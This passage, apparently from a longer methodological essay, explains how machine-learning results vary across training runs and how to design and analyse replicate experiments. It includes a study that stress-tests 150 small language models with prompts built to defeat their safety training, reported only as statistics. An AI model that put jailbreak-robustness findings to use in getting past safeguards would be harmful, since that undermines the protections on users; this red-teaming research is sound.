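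D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the seed. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet test photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested the same models on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.2 points, but pairs of models gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with 24.5% for ordinary photographs from the same categories. To test whether some models were really better than others, they compared the spread in accuracy with the spread expected if errors fell at random among the models. This is close to shuffling a behaviour matrix while letting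 the models' totals vary. The spread was consistent with chance on ImageNet (p = 0.203) but larger than expected by chance on ObjectNet (p = 0.002).

Language models can differ far more. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same copy of BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the data and the initial weights of a small added output layer. On ordinary test sentences, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the answers.

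McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentences where simple word matching gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although both use the same words. On examples of this type, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

Even on this unfamiliar test, the models' results were reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data about equally well, so chance decides which one a run reaches. These differences show up only on tests that include cases where the solutions give different answers.

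Social biases can vary in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. On the ordinary test, the models' ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. But the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those occupations ranged widely, from 0.3 to 0.7. Refusals also vary. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that models pretrained in separate runs on the same data were vulnerable to different jailbreaks, even after the same safety training.

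These findings are compatible with Jordan's, which concern average accuracy on new examples of the kind used in training. D'Amour and colleagues' ImageNet result supports the same conclusion. Jordan also found larger real differences when the test data changed. For models trained on ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.03 points on similar photographs and 0.26 on sketches. Fine-tuning a large version of BERT, which is notoriously unstable, gave a standard deviation of 2.08 points even without a change in the data.

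Searching for a good seed is not worthwhile for someone who wants a slightly more accurate CIFAR-10 classifier. But odd or unsafe behaviour in a language model often appears in situations where the training data did little to determine how the model responds, so it is more like McCoy and colleagues' sentences than Jordan's photographs.

### Clusters and rare failures

A standard deviation is a poor summary when runs differ qualitatively. In each row of this table, ten invented runs have a mean score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.5.

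| Pattern | Scores |
|---|---|
| Even spread | Equal steps from 34.3 to 65.7 |
| Two clusters | Five runs at 40, five at 60 |
| One failure | Nine runs at 53.3, one at 20 |

In the two-cluster case, no run is near the mean, and the developer should look for whatever separates the groups. In the last case, the recipe is very reliable except for an occasional run that scores very badly. The developer cannot tell these cases apart from the mean and standard deviation, but could from a plot of the ten scores.

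Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that for several abilities, the scores of models that differ only in seed can form two clusters. In one experiment, they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed one high group and one low group.

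Zhao and colleagues found something similar in a pretrained model with half a billion weights. Training it repeatedly from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values 80 times and continued training each time. The new data was news text with 10% multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The resulting models fell into two clusters, with some scoring at least 25%, the level of guessing, and the rest scoring close to zero because they had not learned the required answer format. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer instead of counting right and wrong answers. Across the models, values of the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth hump, without clusters.

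Variation between seeds could explain some of the abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Suppose the chance that a run learns a skill rises gradually across three model sizes, from 10% to 50% to 90%. A developer who trains one model of each size may see the two smaller models fail and the largest succeed, and conclude that the skill requires the largest size.

Larger models can differ more across seeds than smaller ones. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and the other on word order. With three layers, the models scored around 70% on a test that separated the rules, which suggests that they followed neither consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. Each of those models had learned to follow one rule consistently, but the seed affected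 which one.

The models in McCoy and colleagues' experiment also formed clusters. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 models. The models that handled word order fairly well and those that relied on word matching were in separate regions of low loss, with worse-performing weights between them.

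The two unusual runs among van der Wal and colleagues' largest models look more like rare failures. Of the 50 runs, only these two, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights, were more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size on the tests where all the models beat guessing. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in training error.

A small sample can easily miss such failures. A researcher who had trained only three of those ten models, chosen at random, would have had a 47% chance of missing both outliers. The two-standard-deviation rule can also miss failures, because they inflate the standard deviation. If eight of ten runs have the same score and the other two are equally bad, each bad run is only 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, so the rule flags neither.

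A run that is an outlier on one measure may be normal on another. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested whether the same collection of models could complete a repeated sequence. All ten 410-million-weight models, including the two outliers, could do it by the end of training. Some of the smallest models never learned it. In the models that did, the ability appeared abruptly, at a time that varied with the seed. A comparison halfway through training might therefore show two clusters that would later merge as the slower runs caught up.

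### Path dependence

AI safety researchers discuss these differences under the name *path dependence*, which Hebbar and Hubinger's *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022) defines as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, a model's early development has a lasting effect, so researchers could learn a lot about the finished model from a safety check halfway through training, and early corrections would tend to last. But two companies that follow nearly the same recipe might get models with different safety properties. If path dependence is low, the companies' models should be similar, but a property seen halfway through training could disappear before the end.

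Hebbar and Hubinger break the idea into several claims, some of which may be true without the others. Final models may vary across runs without forming distinct clusters. Clusters may exist but not be stable, with a run moving from one to another during training. Even stable differences may be hard to detect early. Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that these properties are correlated, but they leave open whether runs that are consistent over time tend to differ more from one another.

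The evidence on path dependence from small language models is mixed. In van der Wal and colleagues' runs, each model's answers became more settled while agreement between models stayed the same, as high path dependence would predict. But the larger models' probabilities slowly converged again after step 2,000, and sudden changes in token loss were similar across runs. Both findings suggest that the data and architecture determine much of the outcome.

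Van der Wal and colleagues also found it hard to predict final scores early in training. For the 410-million-weight models, a reliable prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Statistics of the two outliers' weights did depart from the normal pattern long before their test scores dropped, which looks like an early warning in hindsight.

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested the effect of training history more directly, on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started with the same weights, learned two groups of digits in opposite orders, then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached accuracies above 97% and within 0.2 points of each other, but at that point they still disagreed on about 3% of test images. In a longer experiment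 with five pairs, the networks' internal activity still differed after 50,000 more steps of identical training.

This shows that a long period of shared training doesn't necessarily erase earlier differences. It would show that the order of the digits had a special effect only if the networks with opposite histories differed more than replicates with the same history do.

A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post argued that path dependence is better seen as a property of each training process than of machine learning in general. Results from replicate runs support this view and also show that the same process can be consistent in one respect and not in another. McCoy and colleagues' 100 models performed almost identically on ordinary sentences, but when the subject and object were swapped, some were right two-thirds of the time and others were never right.

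## Separating the effects of pretraining, later training and sampling

McCoy and colleagues' 100 models all started from the same copy of BERT, so comparing them shows how much the results of fine-tuning can vary, but not those of pretraining. To separate the effects of pretraining, post-training and sampling, researchers need several pretraining runs of one recipe, several post-training runs from each base model, and several sampled responses from each finished model. Statisticians call this design *nested* because each post-training run belongs to only one pretraining run and each response to only one model.

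### Variance components

Suppose a researcher measures how often the models from one recipe fail a test. The failure rate measured for one model is

*y* = *μ* + *b* + *p* + *e*,

where *μ* is the recipe's long-run average, *b* is the deviation due to the pretraining run, *p* is the deviation due to the post-training run, and *e* is the luck of the sampled responses. If the three deviations are independent, the variance of *y* is the sum of their variances, σ*b*² + σ*p*² + σ*e*². Each of these is a *variance component*.

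With *B* pretraining runs, *P* post-training runs from each, and *R* responses from each model, the squared standard error of the recipe's estimated average is

σ*b*²/*B* + σ*p*²/(*BP*) + σ*e*²/(*BPR*),

where σ*e*² is now the variance for a single response. Extra responses shrink only the last term, and extra post-training runs shrink the last two. Only extra pretraining runs shrink all three. A researcher with a single pretraining run and unlimited computing power for everything else would still have a standard error of σ*b*.

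The components can be estimated by hand from a small invented example that has two post-training runs from each of three pretraining runs. The entries are failure rates in per cent.

| Pretraining run | First post-training run | Second post-training run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| B | 20 | 22 | 21 |
| C | 13 | 17 | 15 |

The variances within the three pairs are 8, 2 and 8. Their average, 6, estimates the post-training variance (together with any sampling noise). The three means have a variance of 21, which includes some post-training variance because averaging two runs only halves it. Subtracting 6/2 = 3 leaves 18 for pretraining. The standard deviations are about 4.2 points for pretraining and 2.4 for post-training. With so few runs these estimates are rough, and the subtraction can give a negative variance, which researchers usually treat as zero.

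*GSLM2* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction for models that learn language from recorded speech. An encoder network first learns to represent sound, and a language model then trains on its output. The encoder's pretraining accounted for 67% to 98% of the variance between training runs, depending on the test. The variance subtracted came from one layer of one encoder, so these percentages are reliable only if other layers and encoders behave similarly.

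### Pseudoreplication

The standard error of the average in the invented example is √(21/3), or 2.6 points. Treating the six models as independent replicates would give 1.8. With a hundred post-training runs from each base model, the same mistake would give about 0.2, although the real standard error would still be about 2.4.

Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) describes a researcher who wants to know whether leaves decay at different rates at two depths of a lake. The researcher puts eight bags of leaves at one spot a metre down and eight at one spot ten metres down, and finds a significant difference. This is good evidence that the two spots differ, but it is not evidence that depth matters, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much.

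*Pseudoreplication* means testing for a treatment effect without repeating the treatment itself, or with repeats that are not independent. Hurlbert found it in 27% of 176 field experiments. Heffner, Butler and Reilly (1996) note in *Pseudoreplication Revisited* that only 101 of these used statistical tests, so the error occurred in nearly half of the experiments where it was possible.

The *unit of replication* is the level at which the tested condition is independently repeated. In the lake example, the unit is the spot, and the bags only provide measurements of it. For a claim about pretraining data, the unit is the pretraining run, so many fine-tunes of one base model count as one replicate. The three seeds in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, for example, changed only the order of the fine-tuning data and the starting values of a small set of added weights, so they cannot show how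 another pretraining run would have turned out.

Testing one model on many prompts still gives a sample of only one model. Krishnamachari describes a student who simulates a million data packets in one run and reports a sample size of a million, when the student has really observed one experimental unit a million times. The simplest remedy is to reduce each independent run to one number and do the statistics on those numbers.

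*Beyond statistical significance* (2025), a study of tests in many languages, used both retraining with new seeds and random resampling of each model's test results. Resampling takes much less compute than retraining, but it can hide variation between training runs, because even a thousand resamples of one model's answers contain no information about how a model from another run would have answered.

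A single base model can still be useful. Twenty fine-tunes of one base model are a sensible way to test a change in fine-tuning on that model, just as eight bags at one spot are for measuring decay at that spot. Hurlbert objected to combinations of design and analysis that didn't suit the claim. Twenty years later, replying to a critic of the term "pseudoreplication", Hurlbert pointed out that valid tests exist for some experiments without replicated treatments.

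### Prompts cross the levels

Every model in a study usually answers the same prompts, so prompts are not nested within models but *crossed* with them. Crossing adds a component that a purely nested design lacks. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained to act in simulated grid worlds, splits the variance of their scores into four parts:

- real differences between training seeds;
- differences between maps that are harder or easier for every agent;
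- an *interaction*, meaning that agents from one seed find certain maps easier than agents from other seeds do;
- noise, because the same agent on the same map can get a different result on another attempt.

Separating the agent-map interaction from noise requires more than one attempt by each agent on each map. For models tested on prompts, the equivalent interaction measures how much the models differ in *which* prompts they fail, beyond differences in how often they fail.

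Variance components date back to the statistician Ronald Fisher's work in the 1920s. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, estimated them with linear mixed-effects models, which treat some influences on a score as fixed and others as random draws from a population. Their main example was a published method for fine-tuning the language model BART to summarise news articles. They ran the fine-tuning 30 times, once for each combination of three regularisation strengths (which control how much fine-tuning can disturb what the model has already learned), two kinds of random noise and five seeds.

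Differences between articles accounted for 55.8% of the variance in one common score, regularisation strength for 15.0% and the seed for 0.7%. The method's best version scored 0.3 points higher than ordinary BART, but its average over all 30 runs was 1.9 points lower.

Hagmann and colleagues call the contribution of the seeds negligible, which is true as a share of total variance, but that total includes the large differences between individual articles. The seed's variance was 0.00012 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a standard deviation of 1.1 points, more than three times the best version's advantage, so a tiny share of the variance can still be enough to change a comparison between two methods. Every run started from the same pretrained BART, so the analysis does not measure variation from pretraining.

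### A twin study of 150 models

Chang and colleagues used a nested design to test whether models from separate pretraining runs fail the same safety tests. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of language models pretrained with 25 recipes that differ only in their selection of text. For each recipe, they took three models with a billion weights, pretrained with different seeds, and gave each the same safety post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. This produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

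Each model gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 prompts designed to get past its safety training, and an automatic grader decided which responses were refusals. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that were not refusals. Its 3,212 failure rates form a profile, like a row of a behaviour matrix but with rates instead of 0s and 1s. Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the profiles of every pair of models, corrected for sampling noise.

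| What the two models share | Pairs | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run ("twins") | 75 | 0.984 |
| A recipe, but not a pretraining run | 300 | 0.811 |
| Neither | 10,800 | 0.779 |

Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.173, and sharing only a recipe raised it by 0.032. The advantage of sharing a run appeared in all 25 recipes and ranged from 0.145 to 0.209. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the recipe would matter at least as much as the run, but it mattered less.

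The 10,800 pairs in the last row all come from 75 pretraining runs, so they are not independent. Chang and colleagues therefore calculated the main margins of error by resampling whole recipes. The 95% interval for the effect of sharing a run was 0.167 to 0.179.

The profiles were distinctive enough to identify a model's origin. Given one twin, Chang and colleagues could pick out the other from 75 candidates every time by choosing the closest profile. With just 50 randomly chosen prompts, they succeeded 98% of the time. When a model came from an unfamiliar run, they identified its recipe in only 24 of 50 cases.

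### Correcting for sampling noise

Twenty responses per prompt give only a rough estimate of a model's failure rate. If the true rate on a prompt is 50%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so even two identical models would have measured failure rates that correlate at less than 1 across prompts. Without a correction, this noise could look like a difference between models.

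The correction comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who published it in 1904. It starts by measuring how well each profile agrees with itself. Chang and colleagues split each model's 20 responses into two sets of ten and calculated the correlation *h* between the two resulting profiles. Because a profile based on all 20 responses is less noisy than one based on ten, its reliability is

*ρ* = 2*h*/(1 + *h*).

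If *h* is 0.90, for instance, the reliability is 1.80/1.90, or about 0.95. The corrected correlation between models 1 and 2 is

*r*/√(*ρ*₁*ρ*₂),

where *r* is the correlation before correction.

In twelve models from one recipe, the uncorrected correlation was 0.930 between twins, which share a pretraining run, and 0.767 between models from different pretraining runs. Correcting for reliability, by dividing by about 0.945, gives 0.98 and 0.81. The correction raises both figures in the same proportion, so it did not create the difference between them.

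As a direct check, Chang and colleagues also repeated the post-training of the same twelve models with the same seeds, changing only how the work was divided among the chips. The repeated models should behave almost exactly like the originals, and the mean corrected correlation between the two was 0.9999.

This method removes only random noise. If the grader makes the same mistake on both halves of a model's responses, the mistake counts as reliable behaviour.

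### Removing what all models find hard

Much of the 0.779 correlation between models that share neither a run nor a recipe arises because almost all models fail on some prompts and almost none fail on others. The behaviour matrix had the same problem, and holding its column totals fixed solved it. For rates, the equivalent is to subtract the average effect of each prompt's ingredients.

One group of 1,212 prompts made this possible because each prompt combined one of 91 templates with one of 300 requests. An example with two invented models and four such prompts shows why the subtraction matters. The entries are failure rates in per cent.

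| Prompt | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Template 1, request 1 | 90 | 70 |
| Template 1, request 2 | 70 | 90 |
| Template 2, request 1 | 30 | 50 |
| Template 2, request 2 | 50 | 30 |

The correlation between the two models is 0.6 because both fail more often with template 1. For each model, template 1 averages 80, template 2 averages 40, and the two requests average 60 each. Subtracting the template and request effects leaves +10, −10, −10 and +10 for model X and the opposite for model Y, a correlation of −1. The combinations of template and request that make model X fail more often than these effects predict therefore make model Y fail less often than predicted.

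On the real prompts, the correlation after this subtraction was 0.946 for twins, 0.421 for models from different runs of one recipe, and 0.365 for models from different recipes. The gap between twins and models from different runs of one recipe grew from 0.210 to 0.525. So twins tend to fail on the same combinations of template and request, beyond what follows from which templates and which requests work in general. This is much less true of models from separate runs.

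### The average failure rate

The correlation between two recipes' failure profiles does not measure how much their overall failure rates differ. If one recipe's models failed exactly ten percentage points more often than the other's on every prompt, the profiles would still correlate perfectly, even though the average failure rates would differ by ten points.

After correcting for the grader's tendency to miss refusals, Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in average failure rate to the recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. The recipe therefore affects how often a model fails more than it affects which prompts the model fails. These percentages are much less certain than the correlations. The 95% interval for the recipe's share is 12% to 70%, and the shares also depend on the grader and the prompts.

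| Labels and prompts | Recipe | Pretraining run | Post-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grader, corrected | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| Second grader | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Responses on which both graders agree | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Harmless prompts, main grader | 12% | 72% | 16% |

The variance components also show which steps are worth repeating. On the main grader's uncorrected labels, the standard deviations were 3.5 percentage points between recipes, 2.7 between pretraining runs, 2.1 between post-training seeds and 0.15 from sampling. Sampling adds little variation because each model's average covers more than 60,000 responses. Even with one response per prompt instead of twenty, the standard deviation from sampling would be only about 0.7 points.

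Putting these figures into the formula for the standard error gives the precision of each design.

| Pretraining runs | Post-training runs from each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.69 |

Two models from separate pretraining runs are more informative than four from the same run. Reaching a standard error of one point would take twelve pretraining runs with one post-training run each. With fewer than eight pretraining runs, no number of post-training runs would be enough.

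Pretraining also costs far more. A pretraining run took Chang and colleagues about 745 chip-hours, while post-training and testing a model took about 32. The standard formula for the best number of post-training runs per pretraining run is

√(σ*p*²/σ*b*² × *c*ᵦ/*c*ₚ),

where *c*ᵦ and *c*ₚ are the costs of one run of each kind. The result here is 3.7, or about four. Three pretraining runs with four post-training runs each would give about the same precision as four pretraining runs with one each (1.69 against 1.72 points), with about 16% less computing.

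### Rankings that reverse in another run

A researcher might test one model from each of two recipes to see which recipe leads to safer models. Chang and colleagues made every such comparison their models allowed and checked each against the averages of all six models per recipe. The single-model comparisons ranked the recipes in the opposite order 23.4% of the time. The rate was 45% when the recipes' averages were less than one point apart and 0.6% when they were at least eight points apart.

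Rankings of attacks were even less stable. The template with the highest failure rate on one model also had the highest rate on its twin in 67% of pairs, but in only 27% of pairs when the second model came from another run of the same recipe. When one template's failure rate was 10 to 20 points higher than another's on the first model, the order reversed in 2.2% of twins and 25.3% of models from another run. Changing the recipe as well raised the reversal rate for separate runs only to 26.6%. Each template's rate came from 5 to 24 prompts, so some reversals reflect the small samples.

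The reversal rate also depends on how pairs of templates are grouped. Chang and colleagues originally planned to group them by their average difference across six models. With that grouping, pairs with average differences of 2 to 5 points reversed order between runs 58.5% of the time, more than the 50% expected by chance. This happened because the average included the two models being compared. When one template's combined lead over the other on those two models is close to zero, a clear lead on one model tends to go with a deficit on the other. Grouping by the lead on one model alone avoids this and lowered the rate to 43.4%.

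Individual failures carried over better than rankings did. When a model failed a prompt at least 90% of the time, its twin also did so in 75.0% of cases, and a model from another run of the recipe did in 60.9%. Most disagreements between twins were small, with a failure rate just above 90% in one and just below 90% in the other. In 240,825 comparisons between twins, only one prompt had a failure rate of at least 90% in one twin and at most 10% in the other.

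### Repeating the same seed

Twins share a pretraining seed as well as a pretraining run, so either could explain their similarity. To separate the two, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more with its original seed. The starting weights and data order were identical, but the computations were not exactly repeatable. In a separate test, runs with the same seed had slightly different weights after the first training step. By the end of training, the distance between the first rerun's weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between runs with different seeds.

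| What the two models share | Mean correlation of profiles |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.985 |
| The recipe and the pretraining seed | 0.844 |
| The recipe only | 0.814 |

Repeating the seed recovered less than a fifth of the twins' advantage. Most of what twins share therefore comes from one particular run. A developer who lost a model's weights could not expect to reproduce its pattern of failures by retraining with the same seed.

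Even the small advantage of 0.030 is uncertain. Its 95% interval (0.021 to 0.040) accounts for variation between prompts but not between pretraining runs, and all the evidence comes from repeats of a single seed. On harmless prompts, models with different seeds were instead more correlated (0.851) than models with the same seed (0.819).

The seed sets both the initial weights and the data order. To separate their effects, two further runs each combined the initial weights of one existing model with the data order of another. The mean correlation was 0.822 for pairs of models that shared only the initial weights, 0.822 for pairs that shared only the data order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

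The intervals based on prompts put the effects of the initial weights and the data order each within about 0.01 of zero. These intervals, too, can overstate the precision, because the comparison involved only four base models. Leaving out one base model at a time gave standard errors of 0.051 for the initial weights and 0.040 for the data order, so these runs alone could have missed a sizeable effect. The full reruns are better evidence that neither factor has much effect, because they shared both and gained so little.

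### How far the result extends

The grader put the average failure rate at 52.8%. After two authors labelled 400 responses by hand, the corrected estimate was 27.8%. Almost all the errors were refusals that the grader had counted as failures. Because twins often write nearly identical responses, the grader may make the same mistake on both, which would make them look more alike than they are.

To check this, the same two people labelled 1,200 responses from four models. The correlation between twins was higher than the correlation between models from different runs by 0.156 using the human labels and 0.203 using the grader's labels (neither figure is corrected for noise). The grader alone therefore does not explain the difference between twins and other pairs. The size of that difference is less certain, because the 95% interval for the human figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294 and the four models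 came from only two pretraining runs.

The small effect of the recipe depends on which recipes Chang and colleagues compared. The 25 recipes select text from only five groups of sources, and many are different filterings or mixtures of the same documents. The exception was one heavily filtered recipe, whose models had a mean correlation of 0.794 with each other and 0.647 with models from other recipes. For that recipe, the effect of sharing the data was 0.146, nearly as large as the effect of sharing a run, 0.179. A comparison of less similar recipes might well have shown a larger effect throughout.

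Later training can also matter more than the pretraining run. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples, about 13% of the data for supervised fine-tuning, with an equal number from other public sources. Models from the same pretraining run but with different safety examples had a correlation of 0.558, well below the 0.814 for models from different runs with the same safety examples. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the first correlation would be higher. Most of the drop came from one source of prompts whose training examples were among those removed. With the new safety examples, twins were still more alike than models from separate runs, by 0.178. The pretraining run matters more than the choice of pretraining text when the safety training stays fixed, but changing the safety training can matter more than either.

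All 150 models belong to one family and are small by current standards. Three runs are too few to describe the variation within any one recipe, so the main evidence is that the finding recurs across all 25. In one recipe, the effect of model size depended on what the grader judged. When it judged whether responses were refusals, the advantage of sharing a run was 0.204 for models with 150 million weights, 0.211 for 300 million and 0.171 for a billion. When it judged whether responses were harmful, the advantage grew from 0.064 in the smallest models to 0.165 in the largest. These results give no reliable basis for predicting the size of the effect in models hundreds of times larger.

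How much each stage contributes also depends on the kind of training. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on replicates of BERT in which changing the fine-tuning seed altered more of the model's answers than changing the pretraining seed did. Fine-tuning BERT usually adds an output layer with random starting weights, while the post-training seed in the 150 models changed only the order of the examples. That may be one reason later training contributed so little to the differences between the 150 models' failure profiles.

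## Testing a change in training against run-to-run variation

To find out whether a data set causes a behaviour, a developer can train several models with it and several without it, and check whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. The models without the data set are replicates of a control recipe, and the others are replicates of a changed recipe.

Suppose three models trained with a suspect data set invent citations in 9%, 12% and 14% of their answers, and three trained without it do so in 5%, 7% and 10%. The averages, 11.7% and 7.3%, differ by 4.3 points, but the two groups overlap, and models within the first group differ by as much as 5 points.

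### Shuffling the labels

If the data set has no effect, any three of the six scores were equally likely to end up in the group without it. There are 20 ways to choose three scores from six, and a *permutation test* counts how many of them give a difference at least as large as the observed one. The scores without the data set add up to 22. Only one other choice (5, 7 and 9) has a total of 22 or less, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

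This is a null model in the ecologists' sense. It keeps the six scores and the group sizes fixed and shuffles only which score goes with which recipe. It doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution, but it does assume that the runs are interchangeable if the data set has no effect. The developer therefore has to train and test all six models in the same way apart from the data set.

Even when the groups don't overlap at all, the p-value cannot be smaller than one divided by the number of possible splits.

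| Runs of the two recipes | Possible splits | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 1 and 19 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

Comparing three runs of each recipe has the same smallest possible p-value, 0.05, as comparing one changed run with nineteen controls, but needs only six runs in total instead of twenty. This minimum assumes that the developer predicted the direction of the effect. If a difference in either direction would have counted, the minimum doubles to 0.10.

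With three runs of each recipe, the test reaches its smallest possible p-value only if every run with the data set scores above every run without it. If the true effect is as large as the standard deviation between replicates and the scores are normally distributed, this happens about 26% of the time. For an effect twice as large, it happens about 62% of the time.

Testing many behaviours on the same six models brings back false positives. Among 50 behaviours that the data set doesn't affect, two or three should show complete separation between the recipes in the predicted direction by chance. One remedy is to shuffle the recipe labels, using the same shuffle for every behaviour, and record the largest difference across behaviours each time. Comparing the real differences with these maximums accounts for the number of behaviours and the correlation between them.

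*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* applies a permutation test to 15 fine-tuned models. Six were trained only on worked examples of reasoning in Greek. The other nine had a further phase of training that added ordinary conversations. The first group averaged 73.6% accuracy and the second 66.7%. There are 5,005 ways to split 15 models into groups of six and nine, and the p-value of 0.0008 means that about four of those splits give a result at least as extreme as the observed one.

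The models had also trained on different versions of the Greek data, which were not balanced between the groups. When the shuffling kept the number of models per version in each group fixed, only 16 arrangements remained. The real one ranked second, giving a p-value of 0.125, and the lowest possible p-value was 0.0625. As with the ecologists' row and column totals, adding a constraint rules out one alternative explanation but can leave too little variation to detect an effect. The higher p-value is therefore little evidence against the effect. A new experiment with the versions balanced between the groups could settle the question.

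### How many runs are enough

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. For two recipes whose replicates have the same standard deviation σ, the number of runs needed of each to detect a difference Δ is roughly

*n* = 2 × ((1.96 + *z*) × σ/Δ)².

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, and *z* is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. If the effect is as large as the standard deviation, 80% power requires 2 × 2.8², or about 16 runs of each recipe. A t-test requires 17 because it estimates the standard deviation from the same runs. An effect half that size requires about 63 runs of each recipe.

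In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three runs of one recipe scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The largest effect measured between single runs was 6.3 points. By the formula, detecting an effect of that size with 90% power takes about 11 runs of each recipe, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40.

Three runs are also too few to measure the spread itself. If scores follow a bell curve, the sum of squared deviations from the mean, divided by the true variance, has a known distribution called chi-square. With three runs it has two degrees of freedom, one less than the number of runs. In that case the chance of a value below *x* is 1 − e^(−*x*/2), so the limits that cut off 2.5% at each end are

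−2 ln(0.975) = 0.0506 and −2 ln(0.025) = 7.38.

The sum of squares is 2 × 4.4² = 38.7, so the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from √(38.7/7.38) to √(38.7/0.0506), or 2.3 to 27.7 points. Three runs of each recipe would be enough to detect the 6.3-point effect if the true value is at the lower end, but about 400 would be needed if it is at the upper end. Ten runs would have narrowed the interval to between 0.69 and 1.83 times the estimate. The interval also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which is doubtful here because two scores near 76 and one near 69 could come from separate clusters of outcomes.

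An effect must be much larger to be detected by comparing single runs. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so if σ were known to be 4.4, only a difference above 12 points would be significant. Because 4.4 is an estimate from only three runs, the threshold rises to about 27 points. In the 150-model study by Chang and colleagues, where the spread was smaller, single-model comparisons still reversed the order of two recipes in 23% of cases.

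The same limits apply to claims that a change has no effect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* concludes that carefully selecting training examples does nothing, because a model trained on selected examples scored 69.5% and one trained on a random selection of the same size scored 69.0%. But even if the standard deviation is exactly 4.4, these two runs are compatible with a gain or loss of about 12 points. The result is good reason to doubt that selection helped, but it doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

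For a behaviour that a model either has or lacks, the calculation is simpler. If the behaviour occurs in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance of not seeing it in ten runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is 0.26, so a behaviour absent from ten replicates may still occur in up to 26% of runs. If it is absent from three replicates, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 63%. Lowering that limit below 5% takes 59 replicates without the behaviour.

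Comparing two such rates takes many runs too. Suppose a data set raises the chance of a habit from one run in twenty to one in four. Detecting this with 80% power would take nearly 50 runs of each recipe. Measuring how strong the habit is in each model usually takes fewer runs, because reducing each result to yes or no loses information.

### Resampling runs and questions together

A test score depends on the training run and on the researcher's choice of questions. Sellam and colleagues propose the *Multi-Bootstrap* to account for both. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing samples from the existing data with replacement, so a sample may include some items more than once and omit others.

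Here is a small table of results, where 1 means a correct answer.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Run 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Run 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average score is 8/12, or 0.67. To make one bootstrap sample, a program draws three runs and four questions with replacement, say runs 1, 1 and 3 and questions 2, 2, 3 and 4. Each run in this sample has three correct answers out of four, so the average is 0.75. Repeating the draw a thousand times shows how much the average could vary with other runs and other questions. To compare two recipes, the program calculates the difference between their averages in every sample. The p-value is the proportion of samples in which the recipe expected to be better scores lower.

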